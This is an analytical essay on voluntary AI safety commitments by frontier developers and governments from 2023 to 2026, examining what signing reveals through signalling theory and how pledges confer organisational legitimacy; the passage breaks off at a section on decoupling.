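# Non-binding AI safety commitments: what organisations gain by signing them, and what they change

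## What counts as a non-binding AI safety commitment

A non-binding AI safety commitment is an organisation's public promise about how it will handle the risks of artificial intelligence. The commitment itself carries no legal penalty if the organisation breaks it. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have signed or published many of these commitments, often with a government as host. They cover risks such as AI helping people with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and AI systems copying themselves or escaping human control. Some also cover bias, privacy and faked images.

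The definition includes the words "of its own" because no regulator can punish a company for breaking the commitment itself, but other laws may apply to what the company told people about it. *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic AI risk, called company safety policies "voluntary and unenforceable" and said companies could break them without serious repercussions. A reader commented that this was too simple, because a company that had used its safety practices to sell a product might face a claim for deceptive advertising after dropping them.

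### Five kinds of document

Signers of a statement of concern declare that a risk exists or deserves priority, but promise nothing about their own conduct. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, and all could keep building frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) without breaking their word. Such a statement is not strictly a commitment, but it is included here because the heads of these companies signed it and because people can easily mistake it for a promise.

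A statement of principles sets out aims to guide its signers, in terms too general for anyone to check. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Australian government's copy, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), affirms their "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI, a commitment that a government could claim to have kept by pointing to almost any meeting.

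A pledge names something the signer will do or refrain from doing. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese firms signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find dangerous failures), to be open about what their frontier models can and cannot do, and to build internal structures for security. An outsider can at least ask whether a firm red-teamed its models.

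A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In outline, under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. For each, they define a "Critical Capability Level", the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm that way. They run "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds meant to be triggered before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches a threshold, the company assesses the risk and draws up a response plan, usually with security measures against theft of the model and deployment measures, such as monitoring, against misuse. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and for misuse risks it may consider what other models on the market already allow. The company also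 reserves the right to change its approach and has done so, listing four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. All twelve frameworks include some provision for accountability and for updating the policy. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Under California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so these documents are starting to become a legal requirement.

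The last kind is the government-brokered code, where officials persuade a group of companies to accept a common text and then announce the result, as with the White House commitments of July 2023. The kinds overlap. For example, the company commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 are a government-brokered code made up of pledges, one of which is to publish a frontier safety framework.

### The White House commitments of 2023

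On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), opens with three duties. Safety means making sure that products are safe before the public gets them. Security means guarding models against intruders and insiders, and sharing good practice to prevent misuse. Trust means doing right by the public, for instance by making it easy to tell when AI has made or altered an image. Eight commitments follow, two under safety, two under security and four under trust. The companies undertook to:

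1. red-team their models, with their own staff and with outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns;
2. work toward sharing information about risks and dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief would need to copy it;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
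5. develop watermarks or similar means of showing that AI generated a piece of audio or video;
6. publish reports on each major new model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, among them cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are easier to break than others. A company that releases a major model and publishes no report on it has plainly failed, but it is hard to see how a company could fail to work on AI that helps society, since that comes close to describing the signers' business. The commitments about particular models cover only those more powerful than the industry's best at the time or, in the later version set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, more powerful than the company's own best. Ee and O'Brien noted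 in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

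The commitments have no end date. The companies "intend" them to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The administration called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September "an important bridge to government action". On paper, the commitments were temporary, but they last as long as legislators do nothing, and nobody has the job of deciding when a regulation covers "substantially the same issues". Ee and O'Brien left open whether the commitments would help bring about regulation or block it.

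### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Ten months later, the British and South Korean governments announced a second code on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen organisations agreed to it at the start. Nine had already signed the White House text: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu.ai from China.

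The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats all eight White House items, nearly word for word, as "current best practices", and adds a procedure for managing severe risks. Each organisation agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and set out what it will do if it cannot. It also agrees to assign internal responsibility and resources for this work, give the public some information about its progress, and publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France. Finally, each signer promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. This promise, which has no equivalent in the 2023 commitments, partly closes the gap that Ee and O'Brien had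 found between testing a model and deciding whether to release it.

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, the week before the French summit. MLex (2025) identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

### How to read a clause

A reader can understand most of a commitment by identifying who acts, which verb governs the action, what triggers the duty, the deadline, and who checks compliance. The verb deserves the most attention because "will" states a duty, "intend" states a current intention that can change, and "should" is closer to advice.

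Paragraph IV of the Seoul text contains the promise to halt. The companies will "set out explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model's risks meet or exceed the thresholds. Those processes must let companies proceed "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", where residual risks are those that remain after safeguards are applied. If no safeguard can keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy" the model at all.

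The company carries out the commitment and also judges the residual risk ("they assess"). Under this paragraph, companies "will" write a procedure but only "intend" to follow it, so a company that published a good procedure and later departed from it could argue that it had done what it promised. Paragraph VI weakens that argument, because it says the companies will "adhere" to everything above it. The phrase "commit not to" is as firm as language of this sort gets.

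Under paragraph II, each company sets the thresholds that trigger its duty to halt. The government of the country where the company has its headquarters "should" have some input "as appropriate", and the company "should" explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. A company that set its thresholds very high might never have to halt. The framework was due by the French summit. The duty to halt has no date and doesn't need one, but the thresholds must be in place before any model exists that might cross them.

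Paragraph IV does not mention checking. Under paragraph VII, the companies will report publicly on implementation, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Under paragraph VIII, they will explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

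In sum, a signer promises not to build or release a model if the signer concludes that no safeguard can bring the risk below a threshold the signer has set. A company could still openly break this promise by publishing a threshold, reporting that no safeguard could bring a model's risk below it, and releasing the model anyway. But the promise is narrower than the summary at the top of the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), in which the companies commit not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". The summary does not mention thresholds or who decides what is sufficient.

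### Who takes part, and who is listening

Most signatories are developers, though the White House list also includes firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are better known for the software they sell than for frontier models. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, signed both codes and published its own framework. Governments broker and announce the texts, and under the Seoul text they may advise on thresholds. Non-profits draft statements and comment on those written by others. Evaluators such as METR test models and compare companies' published policies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the July 2023 announcement.

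The same person can lead a group that issues a safety statement and advise a company that signs safety commitments. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety when it issued the extinction statement, and a year later he welcomed the Seoul commitments as safety adviser to xAI, which signed them.

The British press release carries about two dozen such welcomes, which show that one text can have many audiences. Hendrycks had legislators in mind when he wrote that the commitments help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up shared standards, help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and inform policymaking. Nick Clegg of Meta mentioned his company's new Llama 3 model and argued for wide access to the technology. Rival developers are also an audience. Google DeepMind warns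 in its framework that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

Several of the texts below came out of a series of international AI summits. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) describes how the summits' focus shifted from existential risk at Bletchley Park to adoption and development at New Delhi.

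- **30 May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- **21 July 2023.** The White House commitments, with seven companies; eight more join in September and Apple in July 2024.
- **September 2023.** The first frontier safety framework.
- **November 2023.** The Bletchley Declaration, a statement of principles with 28 signatories, by MeriTalk's count.
- **21 May 2024.** The Seoul Declaration by governments, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by sixteen organisations.
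- **December 2024.** China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, with seventeen firms.
- **7 February 2025.** Four more companies join the Seoul commitments.
- **February 2026.** The New Delhi Declaration, in which governments stress "industry-led voluntary measures", and the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune (2026) describes the latter as two voluntary undertakings by Indian and global companies. They concern the study of how people use AI and the testing of models in many languages, as reported in DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.
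- **2 June 2026.** A US executive order, with a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier systems. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release it.
- **2 September 2026.** The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity and economic growth.
- **29 September 2026.** The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed and which, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, creates no new regulatory requirements.

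## When signing a pledge tells outsiders something about the signer

Sixteen companies have signed the White House commitments, and twenty organisations have signed the Seoul ones. Outsiders who want to know which of them are careful cannot read their internal test results or sit in on decisions to release a model. They can see who signed, but a careless company can sign as easily as a careful one. Economists have a theory, first applied to job applicants, of when an observable act works as a signal, meaning that outsiders can infer from it something they cannot see directly.

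### Spence's job applicants

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell when hiring how productive an applicant will be. The employer can see the applicant's education, which takes money, time and effort to acquire. Spence asks when the employer can treat education as evidence of productivity.

In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. The employer believes that anyone with a certain amount of education is more productive, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. If the required amount is 1.5 units, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise their wage by 1, so they don't get the education. A more productive worker spends 0.75 for the same raise, so they do. Any requirement between 1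 and 2 units has the same effect. Only more productive workers meet it, so the employer's belief is correct and nobody has a reason to act differently. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. The employer can rely on it only because it is more expensive for less productive workers.

The critical assumption, as Spence called it, is that the cost of the signal falls as quality rises. If the cost were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice. The signal can fail even when the assumption holds. Suppose the employer pays 1 to anyone below the bar and the average wage to anyone above it. If the two kinds of worker are equally common, the average is 1.5, and every applicant will clear any bar lower than half a unit of education, because they would lose more in wages by falling short than clearing it would cost them. This outcome is also stable, so, in Spence's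 words, "there can be stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". He noted that the signal can also fail if education comes only in large steps, so that one step is too little to deter the less productive workers and the next is too much for anyone. It can fail, too, if education is so useful in itself that everybody gets a lot of it.

AI pledges can fail in each of these ways. Companies usually either sign a common text or don't, so signing can't distinguish the more committed signers from the less committed ones. A company that wants business customers will do some red-teaming whether or not it cares about severe risks. And the requirements may be so low that every company meets them. Around the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all published new or updated safety documents. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes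 about AI policy and attended the summit, took this as a sign that the industry was serious about its commitments in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Perhaps it was, but on Spence's reasoning an observer learns least about any one company when all of them do the same thing. The contents of the documents are more revealing because they differ, for instance in whether they set conditions for halting development.

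The comparison with job applicants is imperfect. Spence's employer learns how productive each worker is after hiring them, and drops beliefs that turn out wrong. The public gets much less of this feedback about AI companies, since a careless company can go years without a visible accident, so a mistaken belief about what a signature means can last. But Spence also assumed that applicants enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas the few leading AI developers sign one document after another. If somebody keeps track of whether a company honours its pledges, breaking one can make the next one less credible.

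### The condition under which only careful firms sign

For an AI pledge, let *G* be what a company gains by signing, whether in goodwill, contracts or easier relations with governments. Let *c* be a careful company's extra cost, which is small because the company already does most of what it is promising. Let *C* be what a careless company would have to spend to comply. A careless company can also sign and not comply. It then faces a penalty *F* with probability *p*, the chance that someone catches it. Only careful companies sign when

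*c* < *G* < *C*, and *G* < *p* × *F*.

For signing to tell outsiders that a company is careful, the gain from signing must be more than a careful company's extra cost, but less than both a careless company's cost of complying and its expected penalty for signing without complying.

The chance of detection is the part of the condition that matters most, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose signing brings a gain of 10. A careful company can comply at a cost of 1, so it signs and ends up 9 better off. A careless company would have to spend 40 to comply, so it will either stay out or sign and carry on as before, risking a penalty of 50. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is 5, and the careless company comes out 5 ahead by signing. At 40%, the expected penalty is 20, and it does better to stay out. The threshold is 20%, where the expected penalty equals the gain.

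That threshold doesn't depend on the cost of compliance. If governments rewrote the pledge so that compliance cost a careless company 400, the company would still sign at a 10% chance of detection, since it never meant to comply. Stricter wording without more checking doesn't keep careless companies out, and it may deter some careful ones. More checking is also needed when a signature is more valuable. If signing brought a gain of 30, the chance of detection would have to be above 60% to keep careless companies out.

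Nobody knows the true figures for any AI pledge. The chance of detection under the Seoul commitments may well be low, because the companies largely judge their own compliance. The penalty of 50 is also a guess, and we would need evidence to know how much companies have actually suffered for breaking a pledge.

### What an observer learns from a signature

Real companies differ in what they gain by signing and in how they judge the odds of getting caught, so usually some careless companies will sign and others won't. An observer learns more from a signature when fewer careless companies sign. Suppose the observer thinks that 30 of 100 companies are careful, and that all 30 sign. If 90% of the 70 careless companies sign too, they add 63 signers, and the chance that any given signer is careful is 30 in 93, or 32%, so the observer has learned almost nothing. If only 20% of the careless companies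 sign, they add 14, and the chance rises to 30 in 44, or 68%.

Signing a pledge can count against the signer. In some older industries, poor performers joined voluntary programmes more readily than good ones, so an observer who knew this should have thought less of a company for joining.

So far the gain from signing has been fixed at 10, but in practice it depends on whether the public believes the signer is careful. Suppose a company gains the full 10 only if the public is sure that it is careful, and proportionally less if the public has doubts. With the chance of detection still at 10%, a careless signer expects to lose 5. If every careless company signed, the public would put the chance that a signer was careful at only 30%, and the gain would fall to 3, less than the expected loss. If no careless company signed, the gain would return to 10 and some would start signing again. The number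 of careless signers settles where the gain is exactly 5, which requires half of all signers to be careful. This happens when all 30 careful companies and 30 of the 70 careless ones sign.

Weak checking therefore does some good, as long as the audience gives signers less credit to allow for the companies that sign falsely. If the audience gives every signer full credit, the gain from signing stays at 10 and all 70 careless companies sign.

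### Four ways to pay for a promise

Political scientists have asked a similar question about governments, which often have reason to bluff. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can tie their hands by speaking in public, so that their own citizens will punish them if they back down. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

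A public AI pledge is mainly a tying-hands signal. A company gives up almost nothing when it signs, and it faces consequences later only if it breaks the pledge and somebody notices and objects. An AI company may not have the attentive audience that leaders have in Fearon's model.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ both in when the signaller bears the cost and in whether its size depends on what the signaller does later. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of cost, including two that earlier writers had not treated separately. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the signaller does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs come at the start, but the signaller can offset them by following through. Quek's example is a student who takes graduate courses as an undergraduate to show that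 she is serious about a doctorate. The effort is worthwhile only if she goes on to the doctorate.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their examples include acts by both governments and companies.

| Kind of cost | When the signaller pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Examples from CSET |
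|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it falls only on those who back down | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
| Instalment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes, following through offsets it | Investment in more interpretable models; work on AI investment standards |

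One safety policy can involve several of these. A company ties its hands when it publishes a frontier safety framework. If it also builds a testing facility, that is a sunk cost, and it makes the company's promise to test easier to believe because each later test is cheaper to run. The testing staff's salaries are an instalment cost for as long as the company employs them.

CSET defines costly signals as "statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price" if they back down. By Spence's standard, a signal must also burden a careless company more than a careful one. A testing facility that costs a fixed sum is a small expense for a company the size of Google but a large one for a start-up, so an observer may learn more from the spending about a company's wealth than about its care.

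Outsiders also find it hard to judge motives. Anthropic held back its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product, and the brief's case study of language models treats that decision as an instalment cost, paid in lost revenue. Outsiders could see the delay but had to guess how much revenue Anthropic gave up. If the model was ready and would have sold well, the delay was a real sacrifice that a company indifferent to safety would have been unlikely to make. If the product still needed work, Anthropic lost little revenue by waiting.

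Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

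The participants were members of the public who judged imaginary states and were told the costs explicitly, so the results are weak evidence about AI companies. Earlier experiments also disagree about the effect of sunk costs. In one by Quek, recipients were as likely to give way without the signal as with it. Still, if the pattern holds for pledges, a company that risks only mild embarrassment should expect to gain little credibility from signing.

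### When cheap talk is worth listening to

A promise with no penalty behind it can still tell an observer something when the two sides' interests partly align. Such a promise is cheap talk, a message that has no direct consequences for the sender whether or not it is true. The classic treatment is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender never reveals the exact facts, but at best divides the range of possibilities into a few blocks and reveals which one contains the truth. The receiver can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

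Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a regulator must choose how strictly to supervise the model on the same scale. The regulator wants strictness to match the danger, while the company wants it 0.1 lower. Each considers supervision that is too strict as bad as supervision that is too lax by the same amount. If the regulator believed exact figures, a company whose model had a danger of 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator knows this, so exact figures are useless.

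However, a choice between two words can work. Suppose the company says "high" if the danger is above 0.7 and "low" otherwise. On hearing "low", the regulator sets strictness at 0.35, the middle of that range, and on hearing "high" it sets 0.85. A company whose model is at exactly 0.7 wants strictness of 0.6, which is midway between the two, so it has no preference. Above 0.7, the company prefers to say "high", because 0.35 would be too lax even for the company. "Low" covers a wide range, but the regulator still learns something, even though there is no penalty for lying. If the company wanted strictness to be at least 0.25 lower than the regulator does, even two words would not work.

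The company's honesty in this example depends on its wanting a different response when the facts are different. Companies plausibly do want this for some of what they tell governments and one another. A company that discovers a threat to the whole industry, such as a way to steal model weights, wants others to act on its warning and would gain little from a false alarm. The White House commitment to share information about dangerous capabilities could therefore be useful even though nobody enforces it.

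Careful and careless companies both want outsiders to believe the claim "We are a careful company", and both want the same results from it, such as lighter supervision and more trust. The wording of a general claim of good character therefore can't show which kind of company is making it, so an observer has to look at what the company gives up by making it.

Whether a promise between rivals is informative depends on what the rivals want. If each company would rather be cautious provided that the others are, an announcement can help, because a company that says it will be careful has good reason to follow through once the others believe it. Wildeford describes the industry's position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company gains by cutting corners while others hold back. In that case, every company would promise caution if doing so might get its rivals to slow down, so the rivals should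 ignore the promise. People who disagree about the value of voluntary pledges often disagree about which of these two situations the industry is in.

Many pledges fall between free words and costly acts. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik noted that most theorists had assumed either that people can lie freely or that they can withhold information but never lie. He studied the case in between, where people can lie but lying is costly. One such cost is a penalty for being caught, which the careless company has a 10% chance of facing.

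### Two refusals of the EU code

If signatures are weak evidence, refusals might be stronger, since a company that declines gives something up. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a test. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the code, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers, while its chapter on safety and security concerns only providers of the most advanced models. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code is tied to a law, which companies must obey even if they refuse to sign.

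The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing also carried little risk at first. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules, said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the full code as acting in good faith, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission had no power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models until August 2026.

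A careless company therefore had good reason to sign. The Act's fines did little to deter it from signing, because they apply to companies whether or not they have signed the code. Only an extra penalty for signing falsely would deter such a company. The Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Their signatures show little more than that they preferred this route to compliance over the alternatives.

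Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also sided with European business leaders who feared that the rules would hold back AI development in Europe.

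A sceptic might suspect that Meta expected to fall short on safety and did not want a regulator measuring it against a detailed text. Two facts give this some support. Meta had already signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which no regulator enforces, but refused to sign a text that a regulator would use. And according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had by then made clear that signatories could opt out of individual chapters, so an objection to the copyright rules alone would not have stopped Meta from signing the safety chapter.

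But a careful company with cautious lawyers might have refused for the same reasons Kaplan gave. Meta may also have thought that endorsing the code would weaken its case against the Act. The refusal shows for certain only that Meta thought the drawbacks of signing, including legal and political ones, outweighed the benefit of easier compliance. The measures Meta has to show the AI Office instead of signing would be better evidence about safety.

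xAI's decision is easier to interpret because the company split the code. On 31 July 2025 it said that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reports its explanation that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach. As a result, xAI must show by other means that it meets the law on transparency and copyright. Its refusal suggests that those chapters would have been expensive for it, perhaps because of how it gathers training data or documents its models, and it says next to nothing about how the company handles severe risks. Nor does its signature on the safety chapter say much, for the same reasons that the other signatures do not.

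The earlier arithmetic also applies to refusals. If all careful companies sign, any company that refuses must be careless, but nobody should conclude that about Meta. Suppose instead that one careful company in ten refuses on legal or political grounds. If one careless company in ten also refuses, the refusers are 3 careful companies and 7 careless ones. A refuser then has a 30% chance of being careful, the same as the observer's estimate before the refusal. If eight careless companies in ten refuse, the refusers are 3 careful companies and 56 careless ones, and the chance drops to 5%. Because signing was so easy in 2025, the share of careless companies that would refuse was probably closer to one in ten than to eight in ten.

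A place on the list may mean more now that the Commission has enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The chance of detection has risen from almost nothing, but probably not by much, because the evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A company that stays under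 this scrutiny when it could withdraw gives somewhat better evidence than it gave by signing in 2025.

### Who is watching

Several audiences supply the gain and the penalty in the condition, and they differ in what they can see and what they want. A researcher choosing an employer has the problem that Spence's employer has with applicants, because the researcher cannot judge the organisation's quality in advance. After joining, the researcher can compare the pledge with daily practice better than almost any outsider, and can complain or leave. Staff can also prompt a pledge. Wildeford recounts that after employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract, Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

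Customers see the product but little of the company. They have a direct interest in whether the product leaks their data or gives wrong answers, and a much weaker one in whether it might help a stranger make a biological weapon, because that harm would mostly fall on other people. They are therefore likely to reward only some parts of a pledge. Investors may welcome caution that prevents lawsuits, but a promise to halt development, if they believe it, puts revenue at risk. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants governments to require more openness from AI companies so that customers' and investors' demand for safety can influence what the companies do. CNAS (2026) also recommends mandatory reports to government on certain severe risks, particularly those from models that companies use only internally, which neither customers nor investors can see.

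Regulators can demand documents and test models, which raises the chance of detection, and where they have a law to apply, they set the penalty. But CSET warns that companies and governments may think differently about the costs of a signal, so an official might mistake an easy gesture for a sacrifice or overlook a real one. Courts may also take notice of pledges, because judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, as Wildeford points out. Once most of an industry keeps a pledge, a careless company could face damages for falling below that standard, whether or not it signed.

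Rival companies have the technical skill to tell a serious safety procedure from an empty one, and a commercial motive to expose a competitor's failings. But a company may want to prove its sincerity to them least of all, because a rival that believes the company would halt at a certain threshold also knows when it could overtake.

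## How pledges give organisations legitimacy

Signing a pledge can give a company legitimacy, the general belief that its conduct and role are proper, even when nobody learns anything about its conduct. If every developer in an industry signs the same text, then on Spence's reasoning the signatures don't separate careful companies from careless ones. But each company can now tell a minister or a customer that it has signed, and any newcomer that hasn't will have to explain why.

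Most researchers who study organisations start from the definition of legitimacy in Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, shortens it to the "perceived appropriateness of an organization to a social system". The review leaves out his word "desirable" because it invited confusion with reputation. King and Whetten (2008) explain that an organisation has legitimacy when it meets the minimum standard for its type, and a good reputation when it compares well with the ideal. All twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments can gain legitimacy at once, but they can't all be known as the most careful.

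Deephouse and colleagues distinguish four states of legitimacy. An organisation is "accepted" if people take it for granted, as they do most organisations. It is "proper" if somebody has recently examined and approved it, "debated" if people openly disagree about it, and "illegitimate" if they think it should change radically or close. Frontier AI developers are debated, and some of their leaders have even signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. A pledge announced by a government can move these developers towards "proper", which can have practical value. British Columbia, for instance, once decided to grant access to timber only to contractors who could show acceptable safety standards.

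### Three grounds for accepting an AI company

Suchman's three kinds of legitimacy differ in why the audience gives its approval.

Pragmatic legitimacy depends on the audience's self-interest. If a company lets a government institute test a model before its release, the institute has a reason to support the company, at least while the access continues.

An organisation has moral legitimacy when people judge that it is doing the right thing. For example, someone with nothing to gain from the Seoul promise to halt dangerous development may approve of it because they think anyone building potentially dangerous AI should make it.

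An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people find it easy to understand and take it for granted. Every leading developer may soon have a frontier safety framework as a matter of course, like a personnel department. People would then ask whether a company's framework is up to date, and would be less likely to ask why a private company should decide how much catastrophic risk is tolerable.

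Deephouse and colleagues add regulatory legitimacy, which comes from following the law. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer can also gain this kind of legitimacy from its framework.

### Why organisations adopt the policies others expect

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan tried to explain why schools, hospitals and businesses have so many formal offices, programmes and rules that are only loosely connected to their daily work. They argued that a society develops shared ideas about which features a proper organisation should have. In their account, organisations that adopt these features gain legitimacy and resources, and are more likely to survive, whether or not their work improves.

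In one of their examples, an owner who puts up No Smoking signs avoids a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. In another, managers whose plans fail can point to the economic analyses they commissioned, which perhaps nobody read, as proof that they acted prudently. An AI company could use its safety framework in the same way after an accident.

General rules often fit particular work badly, and close inspection would reveal this. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore let daily work diverge from formal policy, and called this decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Staff assume everyone is acting in good faith. Boards, accrediting agencies and government bodies often make the same assumption, since they too find it easier to accept credentials than to inspect the work.

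This theory applies better to some parts of an AI company than to others. Meyer and Rowan expected appearances to matter most where results are hard to judge. Customers can tell whether a model writes working code, but not whether a safety team has prevented a catastrophe. A company might therefore judge its engineers by results and its safety work by whether the right documents exist.

This doesn't mean anyone is lying. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence produced in this way is "in no way fraudulent", and that producing it may be the best way to get people to do their jobs well. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society better or worse.

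### Two labs with the same policy

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but this does little to achieve the intended goal. They argued that the second form had become more common and had more serious consequences, although most researchers had studied only the first.

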